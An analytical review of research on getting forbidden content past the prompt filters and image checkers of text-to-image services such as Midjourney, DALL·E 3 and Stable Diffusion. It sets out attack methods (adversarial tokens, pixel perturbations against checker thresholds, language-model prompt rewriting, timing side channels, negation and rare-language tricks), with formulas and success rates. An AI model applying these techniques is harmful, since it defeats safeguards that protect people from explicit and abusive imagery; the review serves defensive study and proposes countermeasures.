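These results are even less informative about image checkers, because the detectors only judged the pictures and didn't block any. A picture counted as a success when a detector flagged it as unsafe. One of the three detectors was Stable Diffusion's own checker, which flagged at least one of four pictures for 80.40% of the prompts. A service running that checker would have blacked out the pictures it flagged. The 83.37% success rate therefore applies to a generator that filters prompts with a known word list but doesn't check the images it produces.

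The prompts consist largely of fragments, but deleting these is a weak defense. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 remove everything that wasn't a dictionary word, 87% of the cleaned prompts still worked on Stable Diffusion. The forbidden meaning comes from the combination of tokens, and the remaining ordinary words are enough to convey it. The paper describes the 87% both as 870 of 1,000 prompts and as the share of previously successful prompts. The second reading fits better with the original success rate of 83%.

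### Ten prompts each on Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai

The tests on hosted services, from the autumn of 2023, are better evidence because the attackers didn't know what the services blocked. Yang and colleagues chose 30 target prompts on six themes, made ten adversarial prompts for each, and sent them to Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai, another commercial image service. They counted a target as a success if at least one of its ten prompts passed the filter and produced a picture that human evaluators judged faithful and of high quality. The attack succeeded on 25 of the 30 targets on Midjourney (83.33%) and 27 on Leonardo.Ai (90%).

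The rates per adversarial prompt are much lower. "Overall" in the table means that the prompt passed the filter and at least one of four pictures showed the forbidden content.

| Theme | Prompts | Midjourney, past the filter | Midjourney, overall | Leonardo.Ai, past the filter | Leonardo.Ai, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 50 | 22.00% | 3.96% | 64.00% | 38.00% |
| Blood | 30 | 55.33% | 27.67% | 100% | 86.67% |
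| Horror | 90 | 70.00% | 41.11% | 100% | 85.56% |
| Racism | 30 | 63.33% | 10.00% | 100% | 73.33% |
| Politics | 50 | 66.00% | 42.00% | 100% | 88.00% |
| Famous people | 50 | 100% | 48.57% | 100% | 58.00% |

The average rate over all 300 prompts is about 32% on Midjourney and 72% on Leonardo.Ai. The 83.33% figure is higher than the 32% because the attacker gets ten tries at each target.

Midjourney screened adult content most strictly. Of the 50 adversarial prompts on this theme, 11 (22%) passed the filter, and about two of those (18%) produced an adult picture. Multiplying the two percentages gives the 3.96%. Two successful prompts can cover at most two of the five adult targets, so at least three of the five targets that failed on Midjourney were probably adult ones. The headline rate of 83.33% therefore comes mainly from themes that Midjourney screened lightly, and is a misleading measure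 of how well the service blocked nudity. Leonardo.Ai's filter appeared to check only for sexual content, and every prompt on the other five themes passed it.

The second factor here, 18%, is the share of accepted prompts that produced the forbidden picture, not the pass rate for an image checker. Yang and colleagues describe both services as screening the prompt, and they used only the text attack. Most of the other accepted prompts may have produced pictures of something else, as happened with prompts for famous people, whose names the word list had removed.

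*Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) states that gradient-based methods such as MMA-Diffusion need white-box access and don't generalize to closed services. The second claim is too strong for the 2023 results, since the prompts did transfer to two closed services. It may well be true of services that have since replaced simple filters with language models.

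### Perturbing an uploaded picture

The image attack applies when a user uploads a picture, marks a region and asks the model to redraw it. Stable Diffusion's checker compares the edited result with its forbidden concepts, as it does any other picture. MMA-Diffusion makes a small change, or perturbation, to the uploaded picture so that the edited result scores lower. Formally, it solves

minimize Σᵢ 1[cos(I, Cᵢ) > Tᵢ] · cos(I, Cᵢ), where ‖x − xₐ‖₂ ≤ ε

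Here x is the original upload, xₐ the perturbed one, I the embedding of the edited result, Cᵢ the embedding of the i-th forbidden concept and Tᵢ its threshold. The bracketed term equals 1 if the concept's score exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise. The constraint keeps the total pixel change within ε, which is small enough that a person doesn't notice the difference.

Suppose a checker blocks cats, dogs and rabbits, each with a threshold of 0.20, and an edited picture scores 0.24, 0.15 and 0.21. Only the cat and rabbit scores are over the threshold, so the program adds those two and gets 0.45. It traces the gradient of this sum back through the checker and the image model to the pixels of the upload, changes the pixels slightly and generates the edit again. If the scores are now 0.19, 0.17 and 0.205, the cat drops out of the sum. The dog's score has risen, but it doesn't matter while it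 stays under 0.20. Once every score is below its threshold, the sum is zero and the checker passes the picture. Ignoring concepts that are already below their thresholds lets the program use its limited pixel changes on the scores that still block the picture, which preserves more of the forbidden content.

This attack needs far more access than the text attack. The attacker must have the image model, the checker, all the concept embeddings and all the thresholds. It also requires an upload, so it doesn't work when the picture is generated from text alone.

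Yang and colleagues tested the attack on 60 pictures of synthetic people, with prompts that asked for explicit edits. They first confirmed that Stable Diffusion's checker blocked the edits without the attack. They then tried the same perturbed pictures on two other checkers, MHSC and Q16, without having optimized the pictures for either. The second column of results uses an adversarial prompt instead of the plain request.

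| Image checker | ASR-4, perturbed picture | ASR-4, perturbed picture and adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own (known to the attacker) | 88.52% | 85.48% |
| MHSC (unseen) | 30.91% | 29.09% |
| Q16 (unseen) | 20.00% | 20.00% |

MMA-Diffusion's success rate for passing both checks at once was 85.48%. Adding the text attack lowered this rate by only three points, or about two pictures in this small test. But the attacker knew both checks. With an unknown prompt filter like Midjourney's in 2023, most of the adult prompts would have failed before the image checker ran.

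### Secret checkers and different checkers

The fall from 88.52% to between 20% and 31% shows how much an attacker gains from knowing the checker. The perturbation lowers that checker's scores until they are just under its thresholds, so a checker with different concepts or thresholds may still block the image. An operator who runs a popular public checker unchanged gives attackers this advantage.

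But the test doesn't separate the effect of keeping a checker secret from the effect of using different checkers. MHSC and Q16 were also public, so an attacker who expected them could have optimized against them. They held up better because this perturbation was made for a different checker. Yang and colleagues also don't report how many of the edits MHSC and Q16 would have missed without any perturbation, so some of the 20% to 31% may be ordinary mistakes by the checkers rather than successful transfer.

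When several different checkers run together, an attacker has to get one picture past all of them. If Stable Diffusion's checker and Q16 had both screened these pictures, at most 20% could have succeeded, because that was the lower of the two success rates. An attacker who knew both checkers could add the second one's scores to the objective, but would have to meet more conditions with the same small change to the pixels. Yang and colleagues didn't run this experiment. Keeping a checker secret doesn't hide its verdict on each picture, and two later attacks use those verdicts.

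### OptJail: rewriting the prompt for both checks

*Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* describes OptJail, an attack that uses only prompts. The attacker doesn't need to know the generator's weights or which filters the service runs, but does need to see the prompt filter's verdict (preferably with a reason), the picture, and the image checker's verdict. The attacker also runs a public language model and a public CLIP model on their own computer.

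OptJail deals with the prompt filter first. The language model rewrites the whole target prompt, and the program submits the result. If the filter refuses it, the program returns the refusal and any explanation to the language model for the next attempt. If the filter accepts it, the program uses CLIP to measure whether the picture matches the target prompt, and sends the prompt back if the match is poor. The program keeps recent failures as examples of what to avoid.

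In the second stage, OptJail extends the prompt so that the picture also contains a small harmless element that the image checker associates with safe content. The program learns from the checker's verdicts which element works best, with a reward for passing the checker and a smaller one for staying close to the intended picture. Attention maps showed that the checker's attention shifted from the rest of the scene to the added element. The second stage raised the bypass rate from 59.0% to 75.5% on the default image checker, InternVL2-2B, a small model that processes both pictures and text.

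*Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* also re-tests MMA-Diffusion's text attack, using SneakyPrompt's 200 target prompts. The study gives separate rates for the text and image filters, so the "both" columns below show the range of possible combined rates. MMA-Diffusion's pictures passed InternVL2-2B 59.0% of the time, and OptJail's passed about 75% of the time.

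| Prompt filter | MMA-Diffusion, past the prompt filter | MMA-Diffusion, both | OptJail, past the prompt filter | OptJail, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 85.0% | 44–59% | 99.0% | 74–75% |
| Small text classifier | 17.5% | 0–17.5% | 31.0% | 6–31% |
| Detoxify, a toxicity classifier | 5.5% | 0–5.5% | 97.5% | 72–74.5% |
| ShieldLM, a safety language model | 26.0% | 0–26% | 99.0% | 74.5–75.5% |
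| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.5% | 0–25.5% | 83.5% | 59–75.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 13.5–54.5% | 97.0% | 72.5–75.5% |

MMA-Diffusion did well only against the word list, the kind of filter it was built for. Even then, 15% of its prompts failed because the filter's list differed slightly from the list of words MMA-Diffusion excluded. Its images were also the least, or nearly the least, similar to the target, which probably helped some of them pass the image checker.

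OptJail removes two of MMA-Diffusion's limits. It gets past filters that check the meaning of a whole prompt, and it affects the image checker's result without an upload or any knowledge of the checker's thresholds. On a larger and more varied set of 2,000 prompts, 99.0% still passed ShieldLM and 69.5% passed InternVL2-2B. The small text classifier was the exception, but it also blocked 68.9% of harmless literary or indirect descriptions, a rate few commercial services could accept.

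A picture can pass both filters without showing what the attacker wanted. CLIP similarity is used to estimate whether it matches the attacker's target. Four annotators judged that 78 of the 89 pictures above the similarity threshold fully matched the target, so the measure is reasonable but not exact.

OptJail also depends on what the service tells its users. When the language model rewrote prompts repeatedly without feedback, 47.0% passed ShieldLM. When it saw the filter's response, 91.5% passed, and queries per success fell from 22.4 to 14.5. The response included both a verdict and an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanation added. The researchers ran the filters themselves and instructed them to give reasons. A hosted service can refuse a prompt without giving a reason, and OptJail then falls back on untargeted rewriting.

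Withholding a filter's reasons offers limited protection, though, because prompts optimized against one of the three language-model filters passed the other two at least 80% of the time. An attacker can develop prompts elsewhere, against a filter that outputs its reasons, and send only the finished prompts to the service.

In the one test on a hosted service, prompts optimized on an open model passed DALL·E 3's unknown screening 84.0% of the time without any adaptation. JANUS got only 12.98% of its prompts past DALL·E 3's text filter, but the target prompts differed, and so did the wording, since JANUS doesn't aim for fluent English. The 84.0% measures only how often prompts got through, and the resulting pictures were milder than those from the open models. DALL·E 3 revises prompts before generating an image, which may explain both the high acceptance rate and the milder pictures. The study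 doesn't report how many of the DALL·E 3 pictures were unsafe, and nearly all its figures concern sexual content in English.

### Mirage: an image checker the attacker can't inspect

*Mirage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses an uploaded picture, but drops the hardest requirement of MMA-Diffusion's image attack, which is knowledge of the checker. The attacker doesn't know the checker's design, concepts or thresholds, and sees only whether it accepts or blocks a picture. The attack works on generators with an add-on that takes a picture as part of the prompt and uses an encoder to turn it into an embedding. The attacker needs a similar public encoder and up to 20 queries.

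MMA-Diffusion adjusts the upload by following the real checker's scores. Mirage works only with the upload's own embedding y, as the public encoder computes it, and minimizes

L = −cos(y, yₜ) + λ Σⱼ cos(y, yⱼ)

where yₜ is the embedding of the target, which can be a text or a picture, and the yⱼ are embeddings of concepts that checkers commonly block. The first term pulls the upload towards the target, the second pushes it away from the blocked concepts, and λ sets the balance. For these concepts, Shi and colleagues used the list that Rando and colleagues had recovered from Stable Diffusion's checker, so a leak from one checker became a tool against others.

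The terms conflict because the target is itself an example of a blocked concept. Suppose the target is a particular scene with a cat, the blocked concepts are "cat" and "pet", and λ is 0.5. An upload with a similarity of 0.60 to the scene and of 0.30 and 0.20 to the two concepts has L = −0.60 + 0.25 = −0.35. If a change lowers the three similarities to 0.55, 0.10 and 0.10, L falls to −0.45. The program therefore selects the changed upload, which is slightly less similar to the scene but much less similar to the general idea of a cat. Shi and colleagues expect this separation to carry over to other checkers, because well-trained models tend to arrange related concepts in similar ways even when their boundaries differ.

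If it doesn't carry over far enough, the program makes small random changes to patches of the upload and resubmits it until the checker accepts the result. The text prompt stays harmless, so a text-only filter has nothing to block. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026) also attacks image-editing models through their inputs alone.

Shi and colleagues tested three checkers: Stable Diffusion's own, a classifier built on a vision transformer (ViT), and NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts. They used 100 text targets and 200 image targets. An attempt succeeded if it passed the checker within 20 queries and the result had a high enough CLIP similarity to the target.

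| Generator | Target | Stable Diffusion's checker | ViT classifier | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Text | 84.0% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Picture | 79.5% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Text | 96.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Picture | 98.0% | 28.0% | 97.0% |
| Kandinsky 2.2 | Text | 51.0% | 63.0% | 64.0% |
| Kandinsky 2.2 | Picture | 64.0% | 81.5% | 82.0% |

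SneakyPrompt succeeded 26% to 51% of the time against the same checkers and text targets on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It needed 36 to 40 queries, while Mirage needed two to four. The comparison favours Mirage in one respect, because Mirage can alter an uploaded picture and SneakyPrompt can change only a few words.

The high rates for text targets are partly due to gaps in what the checkers cover. The text targets come from a collection of many kinds of inappropriate prompts, but Stable Diffusion's checker looks only for sexual content. When Shi and colleagues pulled the upload towards the target without pushing it away from the blocked concepts or making further queries, 43% of the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 passed the model's own checker. Pushing away from the blocked concepts raised the figure to 63%, and the queries raised it to 100%.

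The picture targets, taken from a collection of explicit and offensive images, are the harder test. Queries raised the share of attempts that passed from 7.5% to 80.0% for Stable Diffusion's checker, from 0.5% to 18.5% for the ViT classifier, and from 1.5% to 43.5% for NudeNet. The low rates without queries show that the separation from blocked concepts transferred poorly when the target was explicit. Keeping a checker secret helped only until the attacker could query it repeatedly, which suggests that an operator should count how often an account's pictures are blocked and act on it.

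An attacker using Mirage doesn't need to know the image checker but still needs a good stand-in for the encoder. Shi and colleagues used widely available CLIP models against open generators, and they leave open how to find a suitable substitute when a company hides its encoder. They didn't test any hosted service or any service that screens uploads. OpenAI's monitor for Images 2.5 examines uploaded pictures before generation, and it might detect a picture that looks harmless to a person but has an embedding close to explicit content.

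On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with picture targets, adding the ViT classifier to the model's own checker would have cut the attack's success rate from 79.5% to at most roughly 18%, given the same number of queries. Running all three checkers on Kandinsky 2.2 would probably have blocked very little. Every attempt there passed each of the three, usually on the first query, and the attack failed only when the picture differed too much from the target.

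## Where the parts of a screening pipeline disagree

The programs that screen a prompt and the one that draws the picture can interpret the same words differently. Suppose a service bans pictures of cats and a user requests "a room without a cat". A word list blocks the prompt because it contains "cat", while a language model recognizes the negation and lets it through. The text encoder may then give the prompt almost the same embedding as "a room with a cat", and the image model draws a cat. If the service relies on the language model for screening, it produces the banned picture.

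Villa and colleagues looked for mismatches of this kind in DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 and presented the results at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They put 42 base prompts from earlier attacks into 27 languages, including English, and sent each version with three different opening instructions. DALL·E 3 accepted 1,750 of the resulting 3,402 prompts, or 51%.

The rates below describe two models that OpenAI has since retired, but its newer services still combine a language model, an image model and several filters. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* gave developers until 12 May 2026, and Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI would remove DALL·E from ChatGPT on 30 August.

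### What response times revealed

When a service checks requests in stages, the time it takes to refuse one depends on which stage rejects it. A prompt filter can refuse at once, but an image checker can only run once the picture has been generated. The delay can therefore show an outsider which stage rejected a request, even when the error message doesn't. Security researchers call this kind of unintended signal a side channel.

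Response times suggest that DALL·E 2 ran two checks on the text of a prompt. The service refused 25 banned words and names within 0.25 seconds, which fits a simple word list. It also refused altered spellings of the same words, but after longer, more variable delays, so a slower check must have caught what the list missed. Villa and colleagues suspect that this second check compared embeddings, but they couldn't confirm it.

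DALL·E 3's fastest refusal took 1.07 seconds, compared with 0.14 for DALL·E 2. The extra time suggests that the language model revised the prompt before any filter ran, though a slower filter could cause the same delay. Most refusals came within five seconds. A smaller group came at around 12.5 seconds, slightly after most successful pictures arrived, and an image checker probably issued these.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) had already listed these layers: refusals by ChatGPT, classifiers and word lists for prompts, prompt revision, and classifiers for finished pictures. The study's timing measurements added the probable order of the layers and a way to tell which of them had rejected a request. The study describes DALL·E 2 as relying on word lists and DALL·E 3 as relying on a language model, but DALL·E 3 had word lists too, so the contrast is less clear.

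SneakyPrompt gives every refusal at a given point in the search the same penalty, whichever check caused it. An attack could also use the delay before each refusal to identify prompts that passed the text checks and failed only at the image checker, and penalize them less. Villa and colleagues point out this possibility but didn't build such an attack.

Researchers found that ChatGPT sent the user's browser information that it didn't display, including the revised prompt and the stage at which a request had failed. They reported this flaw to OpenAI on 19 October 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it three days later.

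### Comparing the verdicts of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

Villa and colleagues sent the same 84 prompts, all in languages with little training data, to DALL·E 3 and its predecessor to find out whether the two models used the same filter.

| | DALL·E 2 accepted | DALL·E 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 accepted | 47 | 8 |
| DALL·E 3 rejected | 11 | 18 |

DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 disagreed on 19 prompts. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, OpenAI did not keep DALL·E 2's filter in DALL·E 3, because that filter would have blocked the 8 prompts that only DALL·E 2 rejected. The 11 prompts that only DALL·E 3 rejected are not enough to show this, since OpenAI could have kept the old filter and added a stricter one.

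Another possible explanation is that DALL·E 3 applied the old filter after the language model had revised the prompt and removed whatever the filter would have caught. To test this, Villa and colleagues took 100 of the most toxic revised prompts that DALL·E 3 had turned into pictures and sent them to DALL·E 2, which rejected 23. If DALL·E 3 had run the old filter on its revised prompts, those 23 would not have produced pictures.

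The argument is weaker if an image checker caused some of DALL·E 2's rejections, because it could accept one picture and reject another generated from the same prompt. SneakyPrompt's results make this less likely, since every prompt that got past DALL·E 2's filter did so again when reused.

If an operator keeps an old model on sale, attackers can use it to get around the stricter screening of a new one, because the two models reject different prompts. DALL·E 2 accepted 58 of the 84 prompts and DALL·E 3 accepted 55, but an attacker who could use either would have had 66 accepted.

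Villa and colleagues used the same reasoning to test whether DALL·E 3 relied on OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that scores text for 11 kinds of harm. The tool flagged 363 of the 3,402 prompts, and DALL·E 3 accepted 19 of those. They concluded that DALL·E 3 did not use the tool to reject prompts. However, OpenAI says the tool is one of the classifiers that screen messages between users and ChatGPT.

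Both accounts may be right. The large test used the programming interface, and OpenAI notes that the interface's safeguards sometimes differed from ChatGPT's. DALL·E 3 was also much more likely to reject prompts that the tool had flagged, rejecting 95% of them and 43% of the others.

### Prompt revision as a filter

To measure how far DALL·E 3's language model toned down the prompts it rewrote, Villa and colleagues ran each original prompt and its revision through the Moderation API. If M_O and M_R are the lists of 11 scores for the original and the revision, then

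change in toxicity = (‖M_R‖ − ‖M_O‖) / ‖M_O‖ × 100%

Suppose a prompt scores 0.8 for violence, 0.6 for harassment and 0 for everything else. As a vector, these scores have length 1. If a revision lowers the two scores to 0.16 and 0.12, the length falls by 80% to 0.2. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 1, so the themes are the same but less intense.

For the 33 English prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted, toxicity fell by 64% on average, and the median fall was 84%. The average is lower because the language model softened some prompts much less than others.

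OpenAI also used prompt revision to enforce its rules. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* describes an OpenAI test of 500 prompts that might produce a famous person without naming one. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image generation component rejected another 29.0%, and only 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure. The disagreement between the parts helped OpenAI here, because the image generation component caught requests that ChatGPT had let through.

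OpenAI found another mismatch when it built its image checker for sexual content. It first labelled each training picture according to whether a text filter had flagged its prompt. Many labels were wrong, partly because a flagged prompt could still produce a harmless picture. OpenAI then corrected the labels with a tool that examined the pictures. On one test set, the checker's false alarm rate fell from 16.9% to 9.6%, while the share of sexual pictures it caught hardly changed. On a set from the early trial of DALL·E 3, that share rose from 83.0% to 89.8%.

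### Negated phrases

DALL·E 3's language model had instructions to keep certain subjects, such as named public figures, out of the revised prompt. Villa and colleagues found that a negated mention could survive the revision. In the cat example, the language model would remove a cat the user asked for, but leave the word "cat" in place when the user asked for no cat. The image model then received the word and drew a cat anyway.

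The evidence for this attack is thin. Villa and colleagues show two example pictures and give no success rate. They also report a cosine similarity of 0.956 between a sentence and its negation in a public CLIP model. But sentences that differ by one word will usually be similar, and the paper doesn't report the similarity for any other one-word change. The public model also may not behave like DALL·E 3's encoder.

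Other research supports the explanation more strongly. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) reports that models like CLIP typically fail on negation, such as a request for a plain blue shirt with no logos. CLIP learned from captions, which describe what a picture contains and rarely mention what is missing. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of the captions in such training data contain a negation.

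The most direct evidence comes from replacing the encoder. *Know "No" Better* (2025) describes a version of CLIP's text encoder with extra training on negated captions. Image generators followed negation better with this encoder than with the original, which suggests that the encoder is a source of the problem and that such training could help fix it.

CLIP may not need retraining to handle negation. Sammani and colleagues found evidence of a direction in its embedding space that corresponds to negation, and shifting embeddings along it made the model respond to negation. They also warn that earlier fixes may be less effective than they look, because researchers usually tested them by having the model find the picture that matches a caption, which doesn't reliably show whether it handles negation.

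### Languages with little training data

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests using mostly English examples, and the models refuse less reliably in languages that are rare in their training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), an overview of gaps in moderation, cites a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach on a widely used language model. Translating unsafe English prompts into such languages raised the share that bypassed the model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The share was much lower for languages with more training data.

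According to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, ChatGPT translated any non-English prompt into English before passing it to DALL·E 3. A user could therefore write a request in a language in which the language model rarely refused, and the image model could still receive it in plain English that it could follow.

Villa and colleagues ranked languages by their share of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that many developers use for training. English makes up 45.5% of the pages and Yiddish 0.0017%. DALL·E 3 accepted 33 English prompts, about 26% if all 126 versions are counted, compared with 51% across all languages. Acceptance was much higher for some rare languages, but not all. Yiddish prompts produced more than 2.3 times as many harmful pictures as English ones, and Maori prompts more than 1.4 times as many.

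These ratios are based on only 126 prompts per language, and the paper's chart shows at most 20 harmful pictures per language, as judged by an automatic classifier. The toxicity scores are also hard to compare across languages. If the Moderation API misses harm in a Yiddish prompt but detects it in the English revision, the toxicity score will rise even though the language model has only translated the prompt.

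The unevenness may partly reflect how well the model handles each language. This kind of attack works only in a language that the model can translate but in which it seldom refuses. If the model can't translate the prompt, the forbidden meaning is lost.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) found a similar effect when it compared diffusion models with multimodal language models, which process both text and pictures. The diffusion models seemed safe when given unsafe prompts in Chinese, but only because they didn't understand the prompts. The multimodal models understood them and produced many unsafe pictures. As generators learn more languages, a filter that works well only in English leaves more requests unchecked.

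Developers have since widened the coverage of their filters, and say that two families of moderation language models, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, cover 17 and 119 languages respectively. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* points out that the models' multilingual training data consists largely of machine-translated English examples. Translating these examples can preserve the threats and insults in them, but can't add harms that the English data lacked.

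Prompts that depend on knowledge of a particular culture show a related gap. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tested such prompts on five open generators, each with a prompt filter and an image checker. Between 94.4% and 97.8% of the culture-specific prompts passed both checks, compared with 83.6% to 90.7% of the control prompts. The difference is consistent, but the larger problem is that most of the control prompts passed too.

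### Six countermeasures

Villa and colleagues propose six countermeasures, which they describe as relatively cheap patches:

1. Statistically-sensible delays: the service holds back each refusal for as long as a successful request might have taken.
2. Post-facto redaction: once the image model has used the revised prompt, the service deletes it from the conversation, so that no user can coax it out of the language model.
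3. Multilingual awareness: the service detects prompts in other languages and translates them before filtering.
4. Rejection caching: the service remembers rejected prompts for a time and refuses repeats at once.
5. API filtering: the service sends the user's browser or program only the information it needs.
6. Guardrail backporting: the operator gives its older models the same filters as its newest one.

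Most of these six measures make the filters harder to study but leave the mismatches in place. Multilingual awareness is the exception, because it aims to show the filter an English version of the user's request. None of the six deals with negation, which would require changing the text encoder or using a revising model that deletes a forbidden subject even from a negated phrase.

### Building prompts without querying the target

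If filters and generators differ in predictable ways, an attacker might find a working prompt without contacting the service. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, make this claim and call the underlying mismatch the Filter-Generator Discrepancy. Let A_F(x, c) stand for how recognizable the concept c is to the filter in a prompt x, and A_G(x, c) for how recognizable it is to the generator. A changed prompt x′ exploits the discrepancy if

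A_F(x′, c) ≪ A_F(x, c) and A_G(x′, c) ≈ A_G(x, c)

For example, a change might cut the filter's recognition of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.1 while the generator's falls only from 0.9 to 0.85.

Li and colleagues identify tokenization and meaning as two places where the parts of a pipeline can disagree. Many text classifiers replace a string they can't split into known pieces with a blank placeholder, while CLIP splits it into fragments that may preserve part of the word. A language model also takes account of negation and sentence structure, which CLIP largely doesn't.

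The attacker can't measure A_F or A_G on a hidden system, so the method estimates them with public models. Two filters, a small classifier and a language model, score the risk of each candidate prompt, and a CLIP model measures how much of the original meaning remains. The program keeps the higher of the two risk scores, so a prompt has to score low with both filters. For example, a prompt that scores 0.1 with one and 0.7 with the other counts as 0.7. The program then recombines and alters the best candidates over many rounds.

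"Zero-query" is therefore accurate only in that the program builds the prompt without querying the target service. It queries its own stand-in filters many times, and the attacker still has to send the finished prompt to the service.

Li and colleagues tested how well the prompts transfer on 150 unsafe requests, 120 of them sexual. They paired two filters, a small classifier called DistilBert-NSFW and Google's language model ShieldGemma, with three versions of Stable Diffusion. The table gives the share of prompts that got past each filter and the average ASR-4, measured with the detectors MHSC and Q16, over all six combinations.

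| Stand-in filters | Past DistilBert-NSFW | Past ShieldGemma | ASR-4 (MHSC) | ASR-4 (Q16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 80.00% | 10.67% | 25.22% | 28.56% |
| Language model only | 66.00% | 43.33% | 29.67% | 32.23% |
| Both | 75.33% | 49.33% | 29.22% | 33.34% |

Prompts built against the classifier alone passed another classifier 80% of the time but ShieldGemma only 10.67% of the time, so an attacker who guesses the wrong type of filter gains little from the method. Building prompts against both a classifier and a language model reduces that risk, but it improves the bypass rate more than the success rate. Almost as many requests led to an unsafe picture with the language model alone as with both.

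The strongest earlier method in the comparison had an average ASR-4 of about 21% with either detector. Without the rules that pick out changes likely to exploit the discrepancy, Li and colleagues' program still reached 25.67% with MHSC and 28.78% with Q16. About half of the full program's lead with MHSC, and more than half with Q16, therefore comes from the rest of the method. This isn't evidence that the discrepancy is unimportant, because the search still rewards prompts that look harmless to the filters and keep their meaning for CLIP.

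The six combinations had no image checker that could block a picture. OpenAI's GPT-image-2, whose safeguards are undisclosed, was a harder target. It returned a picture for 93.33% of the prompts, and ASR-4 was 26.67% with MHSC as the detector and 40.00% with Q16. These percentages fit a sample of 45 prompts. If that is the sample size, the two detectors differ by six prompts on the same pictures, and the method beat the next best one by three prompts with MHSC and two with Q16, too few to establish a ranking. Li and colleagues report no human check of the results.

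GPT-image-2 returned a picture at least 77.78% of the time for every method tested. It always returned one for prompts from MMA-Diffusion, but MHSC classified none of these pictures as unsafe when there was only one per prompt. Those prompts had probably lost their forbidden meaning, in which case the service had no reason to block them.

Counting an account's refusals is less useful if attacks prepared without queries work even some of the time, because an attacker who does all the searching offline may send only a few prompts. Li and colleagues suggest that developers bring the filter's representation of a prompt closer to the generator's, or coordinate the checks across the pipeline.

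OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-image-2 as well, on 10 February 2027, and recommends its 2.6 models instead. OpenAI's safeguards change more gradually than its models. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published the day GPT-image-2 was released, describes a safety system with the same foundations as that of Images 1.5. OpenAI built the system for Images 2.5 on those foundations too, with added safeguards. A weakness in one model's screening may therefore outlast the model, but the results for GPT-image-2 can't show whether this weakness did.

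## Rewording a forbidden request in ordinary language

SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion replace forbidden words with stray words or fragments. Hardly anyone would write such prompts, so an operator can look for them. From 2023 on, researchers increasingly wrote adversarial prompts in ordinary English, usually with the help of a language model. These prompts get past a check for gibberish, and they can also get past a filter based on meaning, since an innocent description can produce a picture that looks forbidden.

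### How odd wording gives a prompt away

The usual measure of oddness is perplexity, which shows how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the language model gives a token after processing the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/30, the perplexity would be 30.

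*Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2024) and *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) report the perplexity of prompts from six attacks, including their own. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion both build strings with a public text encoder. DACA uses a language model to split a request into harmless-looking descriptions of its parts.

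| Attack | Perplexity, Dong and colleagues | Perplexity, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 4,985–87,553 | 33,989 |
| MMA-Diffusion | not tested | 6,474 |
| SneakyPrompt | 338–1,147 | 882 |
| Perception-guided Jailbreak | not tested | 185 |
| DACA | 38–80 | 36 |
| JailFuzzer | 28–39 | not tested |

Dong and colleagues tested their attack, JailFuzzer, against a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that blocked prompts with unusual wording, as measured by perplexity. The threshold was the highest perplexity among 200 plainly worded unsafe prompts. JailFuzzer still succeeded every time, and its average number of queries rose only from 7.04 to 7.76.

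Text classifiers also react to odd strings. Jiang and colleagues tested one on three sets of 100 sexual prompts and found that two attacks, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, made the prompts easier to detect. Between 10% and 15% of the prompts in each set passed in their original wording, compared with at most 5% after MMA-Diffusion rewrote them and none after Ring-A-Bell did.

Some hosted services let gibberish through, however. Huang and colleagues sent MMA-Diffusion's strings to five commercial generators, which accepted between 59% and 94% of them. Such strings also often lose the forbidden meaning. In *SurrogatePrompt*, Ba, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tried SneakyPrompt's published prompts on Midjourney, which flagged most of them and didn't produce unsafe pictures from the few it accepted.

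### Innocent words for a forbidden picture

Ba and colleagues argue that rewording works because the filter learns from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, while the image model learns from pictures and captions without such labels. A phrase that no labeller would object to may therefore still lead the image model to produce a forbidden subject. Their attack, SurrogatePrompt, finds the part of the target prompt most likely to trigger the filter and replaces it with another expression.

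The researchers thought of some substitutes themselves and got others from ChatGPT and from a Midjourney function that describes an uploaded picture in words. Midjourney's filter was more lenient with problematic wording when this function had produced it. The attacker needs only a laptop and an ordinary account, which cost $30 a month at the time. The method can produce candidate prompts automatically, but unlike SneakyPrompt, it doesn't learn from the service's responses, so each candidate the attacker tries takes one query.

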